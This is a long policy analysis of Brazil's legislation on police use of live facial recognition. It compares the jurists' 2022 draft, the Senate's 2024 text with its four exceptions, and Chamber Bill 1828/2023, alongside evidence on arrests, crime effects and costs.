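The fugitives are also a more mixed group than the Federal Police's warnings about terrorism and trafficking suggest. In central Rio, 148 of the 248 people arrested owed child support, and the 2022 draft's exception for prosecuting crimes would not have allowed the police to search for them. Another 42 were wanted for robbery and 13 for murder, including the murder of women. São Paulo's six-month report puts almost half the arrests under "other", nearly all of them for child support according to a critical study cited by AFP. But São Paulo's report also lists 38 people wanted for homicide and 28 for rape.

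Some of these people would have been caught anyway. Police in central Rio served 699 arrest warrants in 2024, about 96 more than the annual average for 2016 to 2019, while the cameras accounted for 248. The cameras may therefore have replaced some ordinary police work, though one year in one district is weak evidence.

São Paulo's government credits Smart Sampa with a drop of nearly 15% in robberies in 2025, as well as with arrests. But robberies may have been falling for other reasons. In *Public Security, Algorithmic Surveillance and Constitucional Safeguards*, Monteiro tries to separate a programme's effect from other causes using difference-in-differences. This method compares the change in crime where a programme operates with the change in similar places without it, on the assumption that both would otherwise have followed the same trend. Monteiro found no statistically significant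 effect on crime or police productivity. In *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*, a presentation to the Chamber of Deputies, Nunes reports the same result for crime from a study that used the same method and may be the same study.

This is the best available evidence on crime, and it counts against the city's claim. The cameras could still have an effect too small to distinguish from the normal variation in crime figures.

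The evidence from other cities is weaker. In Expresso Carioca's *Uso do reconhecimento facial preocupa entidades*, a researcher from CESeC's monitoring project says that muggings and crimes against life in Salvador did not change significantly between 2019 and 2022, and that crime rose during Rio's 2019 pilot. Like the city's figure for robberies, these comparisons over time cannot show what would have happened without the cameras, and the Salvador period includes the pandemic.

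### What it costs

The systems have kept spreading. CESeC/DPU told the Chamber there were 337 active projects, with 81 million people potentially under surveillance. The press report on the survey gave 376 projects and nearly 83 million people in April 2025, and Nunes later gave 442 and 87 million. These counts are not limited to police projects, since CESeC's earlier totals also included many in education. The population figures estimate how many people the cameras could reach, not how many the police have scanned.

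National spending is harder to establish. The survey found at least R$160 million in public investment, based on information from 23 of the 27 states (counting the Federal District). Yet Transparência Brasil puts Bahia's spending alone at R$600 million since 2019, so the survey's figure must be far too low or cover a much narrower range of spending.

Smart Sampa costs about R$10 million a month, or roughly R$50,000 for each of the 1,198 fugitives jailed during the six months covered by the city's report. The true cost per fugitive is lower, because the same money pays for cameras that find stolen vehicles and help women under court protection. Bahia's figures come to nearly R$400,000 per arrest, though the spending and arrest totals may not cover the same period.

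CESeC argues that the money spent on facial recognition would do more good elsewhere. Nunes found towns in Bahia that had received the technology even though sanitation services reached fewer than 5% of homes. The Federal Police's warning about waste applies only to money already spent, and a ban would save São Paulo at least part of what it pays each month.

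## How did the Senate and the Chamber of Deputies change the rule?

On 10 December 2024, the Senate passed a text that turned the jurists' moratorium into a ban, but with exceptions that would let the police continue nearly everything they now do with live facial recognition. The jurists' 2022 draft would have required police forces to switch off their cameras until Congress passed a second law. The Chamber of Deputies was still working on the Senate's text in August 2026. Around the same time, it passed a separate bill on facial recognition by public bodies.

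### A ban that allowed more

Pacheco's 2023 bill kept article 15 as the jurists had written it. That August the Senate created a temporary committee to examine the AI bills together, and Eduardo Gomes, a senator from the right-wing Liberal Party, became its rapporteur. He presented a preliminary text on 24 April 2024.

Article 15 had permitted police use under certain conditions. Gomes's version, which Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) reprinted in a letter to him, instead prohibited real-time remote identification in spaces open to the public, with four exceptions: criminal investigations and trials, searches for victims and missing people, crimes *em flagrante*, and the execution of arrest warrants and other court orders.

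This was much looser for the police than the 2022 draft, though it sounds stricter. Gomes had dropped the requirement for a specific federal law, so the police could have relied on the exceptions from the day the AI law took effect. The exception for arrest warrants was also new, and it alone would have legalised most of what the street cameras do.

Gomes set stricter conditions for use in investigations. A judge had to authorise it in advance and give reasons, there had to be reasonable evidence against the suspect, and the police had to have no other way of obtaining the proof. These conditions closely follow Brazil's 1996 law on telephone tapping. The analogy is limited because a camera in a metro station affects every passenger, not just the users of one phone line and the people who call it.

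In June, Gomes (2024) reported to the committee on ten bills at once. Senator Marcos Pontes had proposed replacing Bill 2338 with a 22-article text that assessed a system's risk by the likelihood and impact of harm. The Senate kept the jurists' approach, which included a list of forbidden systems.

### The campaigners' amendments

The letter to Gomes, dated 9 May 2024, came from the campaign *Tire meu rosto da sua mira*, the coalition and four other groups, including a criminal justice network and a research group at the public defenders' national school. They wanted to remove every exception to the prohibition.

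The campaigners complained that Gomes had removed even the original bill's minimum guarantees, meaning above all the need for a federal law. They had rejected a moratorium in 2022, but two years later they were defending its main condition because the alternative had become worse.

They also argued that a camera used under any of the exceptions would still scan everyone who walks past. That is true of any exception for live identification, however narrow, so better drafting could not have resolved this objection.

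Coalizão Direitos na Rede warned that the exception for crimes *em flagrante* could greatly increase the number of Brazilians in biometric databases. A watchlist of wanted people cannot identify a robber who has no warrant against him. To identify him, the police need photographs of the general population, such as those on driving licences or identity cards.

The letter also objects to identification in public "in real time or not", which suggests that the campaigners wanted to stop searches of recorded footage as well. Two other amendments went beyond policing:

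- The ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities would also cover systems that restrict children's freedom or the development of their personality. The campaigners had facial recognition in schools in mind, and cited a report on the monitoring of pupils' emotions in Paraná.
- The bans on systems of excessive risk would cover developing and distributing them, as well as deploying and using them.

The Senate accepted part of the second proposal, and its final text also forbids development. This makes little difference for facial recognition, because a company can develop the same software for the uses that the exceptions allow.

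In July 2024, the coalition urged Brazil to pass the AI bill and also to ban facial recognition by the police, according to Biometric Update's *As Brazil debates AI bill, calls for facial recognition bans emerge*. The coalition called the bill a good guide for regulation that still needed improvement. It did not make its support for the bill conditional on the ban. This was reasonable for groups that cared about the rest of the bill, but it probably gave senators little reason to agree to the ban.

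### What the Senate passed

The final negotiations between government and opposition were over passages on disinformation and the integrity of information, not facial recognition. Gomes removed some passages to get a deal, according to Brasil de Fato (2024), and the special committee then approved the bill on 5 December 2024. The full Senate passed it five days later. The bill had attracted nearly 200 amendments, Brasil de Fato reported.

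The committee approved the bill by symbolic vote, in which members do not record individual votes. The result therefore reflects a deal between parties and does not show how many senators supported the exceptions for police cameras.

In the Senate text the rule is item VII of article 13, which lists the systems of excessive risk. The article forbids "remote biometric identification systems, in real time and in spaces accessible to the public", except in four situations:

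1. **Investigations and trials.** A judge must authorise the use in advance and give reasons. There must be reasonable evidence that the suspect took part in a crime, the police must have no other available way to obtain the proof, and the offence must not be a minor one.
2. **Victims, missing people and emergencies.** The police may search for victims of crime and missing people, or act when there is a serious and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. They need no judge's authorisation under this item.
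3. **Crimes *em flagrante*.** The crime must carry more than two years of imprisonment, and the police must inform a judge immediately. This gives urgent cases the procedure that the 2022 draft lacked.
4. **Fugitives and court orders.** The police may recapture escaped defendants and carry out arrest warrants and restrictive measures ordered by a court. A restrictive measure could be an order for a violent man to stay away from his former wife.

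A separate paragraph applies to all four and requires the use to be proportionate and strictly necessary to the public interest, with due process, judicial control and protection against discrimination. The responsible official must also review the software's result.

| | 2022 draft | Senate text (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Excessive risk, but in a separate article | Excessive risk, on the list of forbidden systems |
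| Searches covered | Continuous | Real-time |
| Users covered | Public security | Anyone |
| Further federal law | Required | Not required |
| Judicial authorisation | Always | Only for investigations and trials; notice to a judge for crimes *em flagrante* |
| Offences covered | For prosecutions, maximum above two years of *reclusão* | For investigations, any offence that is not minor; for crimes *em flagrante*, more than two years of imprisonment; for warrants, no minimum |
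| Arrest warrants | No exception | Express exception |
| Human review | The official responsible | The official responsible |

The change from "continuous" to "real-time" settles one doubt about the earlier draft. The ban would not apply to nightly searches of recorded footage, because they are not in real time. If live scanning became difficult, the police could search the recordings a few hours later, although they would lose the chance to stop the person on the spot.

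The Senate text is stricter in one respect, because its ban is not limited to public security. Read literally, it would forbid a supermarket from comparing customers' faces with a list of suspected shoplifters. None of the exceptions clearly covers this use, and the requirement for review by a public official suggests that the Senate wrote them with only the state in mind.

### The same man at the same station

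The metro camera again links a man to an outstanding arrest warrant for theft. Under the Senate text, that warrant is enough for the police to use the camera, without a federal law on facial recognition or a separate judge's order. An official must compare the two faces, and if they match, the police may stop him.

The exception also now covers any arrest warrant, whether the person wanted is awaiting trial, has a sentence to serve or owes child support.

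If detectives only suspect him of the theft and have no warrant, the rules for investigations apply. They must persuade a judge that they have reasonable evidence against him and no other way to prove the case. Simple theft is serious enough to qualify, but they would find it hard to show that there is no other way when the shop has witnesses and its own recordings. If they have grounds for an arrest warrant, they would do better to request one and then use the cameras without further permission.

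His lawyer's best argument would be that the scan failed the requirement of strict necessity, because the police scanned perhaps 100,000 passengers that day and could have looked for one thief at his home. But the Senate text lists the execution of warrants as a legitimate use, so a judge may well conclude that the senators had already weighed this objection.

### Do the exceptions swallow the ban?

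Transparência Brasil's criticism that the exceptions cover all current police uses is nearly right. All the arrests that followed alerts in central Rio in 2024 were on warrants, so the Senate text would have allowed those searches, even the ones for people who owed child support. It would also have allowed São Paulo's searches for missing people.

But some uses would remain illegal. The police could not run a live search to learn who was attending a demonstration, since attending one is neither a crime nor grounds for a warrant. They also could not keep a watchlist of people they merely found suspicious. The campaigners fear these uses most, and a law that forbids them is better than the current lack of one. Enforcing it would be hard, because people walking past a camera cannot tell which list the software is searching.

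The text may also make outdated watchlists unlawful. It allows the police to carry out arrest warrants, and a warrant is no longer valid once a court withdraws it. If so, São Paulo would find it hard to blame only the courts when its guards detain people over withdrawn warrants, since the city would have had no legal basis to search for them.

Article 13 sets no limit on the length of the watchlist, the number of cameras or the similarity threshold. A city could double its list and produce many more false matches while staying within the exceptions. The only constraint would be the general wording on proportionality and necessity, which the police would be the first to interpret.

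### The Chamber's rapporteur wants fewer limits

In the Chamber of Deputies the bill went to a special committee, whose rapporteur was Aguinaldo Ribeiro of the centre-right party Progressistas. At one of the committee's hearings, on 30 September 2025, CESeC's coordinator, Nunes, listed false suspicions, the intimidation of demonstrators and restrictions on people's movement among the risks of police use. He also argued that the technology overloads the police. There is some evidence for this in Rio, where patrols responding to many of the alerts found nobody.

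Ribeiro called the Senate text "too restrictive", according to Ground News (2025), which summarised a column by the journalist Mônica Bergamo. Transparência Brasil dates the statement to 26 November and describes his proposal as loosening the rules on facial recognition in public spaces.

The Senate had already allowed the police to use cameras to look for anyone with a warrant, however minor the offence and without a judge's order for the cameras, so it is not obvious what Ribeiro had left to loosen. He could have dropped the need for a judge's approval in investigations, removed the test of strict necessity or lowered the threshold for crimes *em flagrante*. He could also have exempted private companies, for which the Senate text is restrictive.

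The coalition and the campaign replied in December 2025 by asking Ribeiro to abandon the plan. They called looser rules unconstitutional and asked for mechanisms to regulate the technology. The campaign had demanded a total ban in 2022, but now it asked for controls and limits in a bill that allowed the technology. The campaigners may still have wanted a ban, but a demand to delete all the exceptions had little chance in the Chamber because the rapporteur was proposing to weaken the Senate text.

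Ribeiro's report was still unfinished in June 2026. *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (Correio do Povo, 2026) reports that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. Motta said that progress depended on first talking to the Senate, according to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026).

He would want an agreement because the senators could otherwise reject Ribeiro's changes and restore their own wording. Bill 2338 began in the Senate, so under the Constitution any amendments by the Chamber go back there for a final decision.

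### A second bill for the cameras

The Chamber was also working on its own bill, Bill 1828/2023, which the deputy Rodrigo Gambale had introduced. Isnaldo Bulhões Jr. wrote the substitute text that was ready for the floor in July 2026. According to the summary the Chamber published on 10 July, the substitute permits facial recognition cameras in bus, train and metro stations, on platforms and inside carriages, in public streets, and in public offices and buildings.

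The bill requires users to be transparent, keep the data secure and respect fundamental rights, and it provides for human intervention. Public bodies may make agreements with transport companies to modernise and integrate their systems. To search for a missing person, the authorities need a formal request from a relative or a competent authority, and the search must have a time limit and leave an auditable record.

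The time limit could spare people like those in São Paulo whom the authorities took to police stations only to close their missing-person cases. At least some of those reports were probably no longer needed, and a deadline would remove such names from the list.

The bill also forbids mass surveillance, which is hard to reconcile with permission for cameras that scan everyone. In their 2024 letter, the campaigners called such scanning mass surveillance, and on their reading the ban would cancel the permission. A court would more likely interpret the bill in a way that keeps both in force. It might decide, for example, that the police may scan every face but may not store the faces of people who match nobody or track their movements through the city.

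The summary mentions neither a judge's authorisation nor a minimum penalty. If the final bill has neither, it would give the police the express legal basis they now lack while setting fewer conditions than the Senate's AI text. It could have counted as the specific federal law that the jurists required, but it probably would not have been sufficient, because article 15 also listed safeguards that such a law had to contain.

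The Chamber passed the bill and sent it to the Senate. Deputies' floor amendments may have made the text the Senate received different from the July version. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023* (2026), the bill's official record, describes it as covering public authorities and operators of essential public services, which would include a private company running a metro line.

### What if Congress passes both?

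Bill 1828 mainly lists places, while the Senate's AI text lists purposes. In many cases the police could comply with both, for example by using a camera in a metro station, a permitted place, to search for someone with an arrest warrant, a permitted purpose. For missing people, Bill 1828 would add a formal request and a time limit to the Senate text's exception.

Bill 1828 and the AI bill could conflict if a metro company used live facial recognition to keep out people it had banned for vandalism. Bill 1828 appears to permit this, while the AI bill would forbid it because the company's own list is not a court order. The later statute would usually prevail, but a general statute does not normally displace a more specific one. Bill 1828 is more specific, so the metro company would have a good argument whichever bill passed last. Congress could avoid the dispute by adding a sentence to either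 bill saying that the AI law's limits also apply to these cameras.

The order of proceedings also favours supporters of the cameras. Bill 1828 began in the Chamber, so the Chamber would make the final decision on any Senate amendments. The senators could still stop the bill by rejecting it, but if they added their four exceptions, the deputies could remove them.

The Senate registered Bill 1828 on 1 September 2026, and its leadership then had to decide which committees would examine the bill. Bill 2338 was still with Ribeiro on 25 August, during the election campaign, when PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) described him as its rapporteur. With many steps left and a general election in October, it is very unlikely that either bill had become law by December 2026.

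Both bills can continue in the new Congress, which takes office in February 2027, because under each house's rules, bills from the other house survive the end of a legislature. But the Chamber's special committee expires with the old legislature. If it has not voted by then, the deputies may have to start again with a new committee, and possibly with a rapporteur who does not find the Senate text too restrictive.
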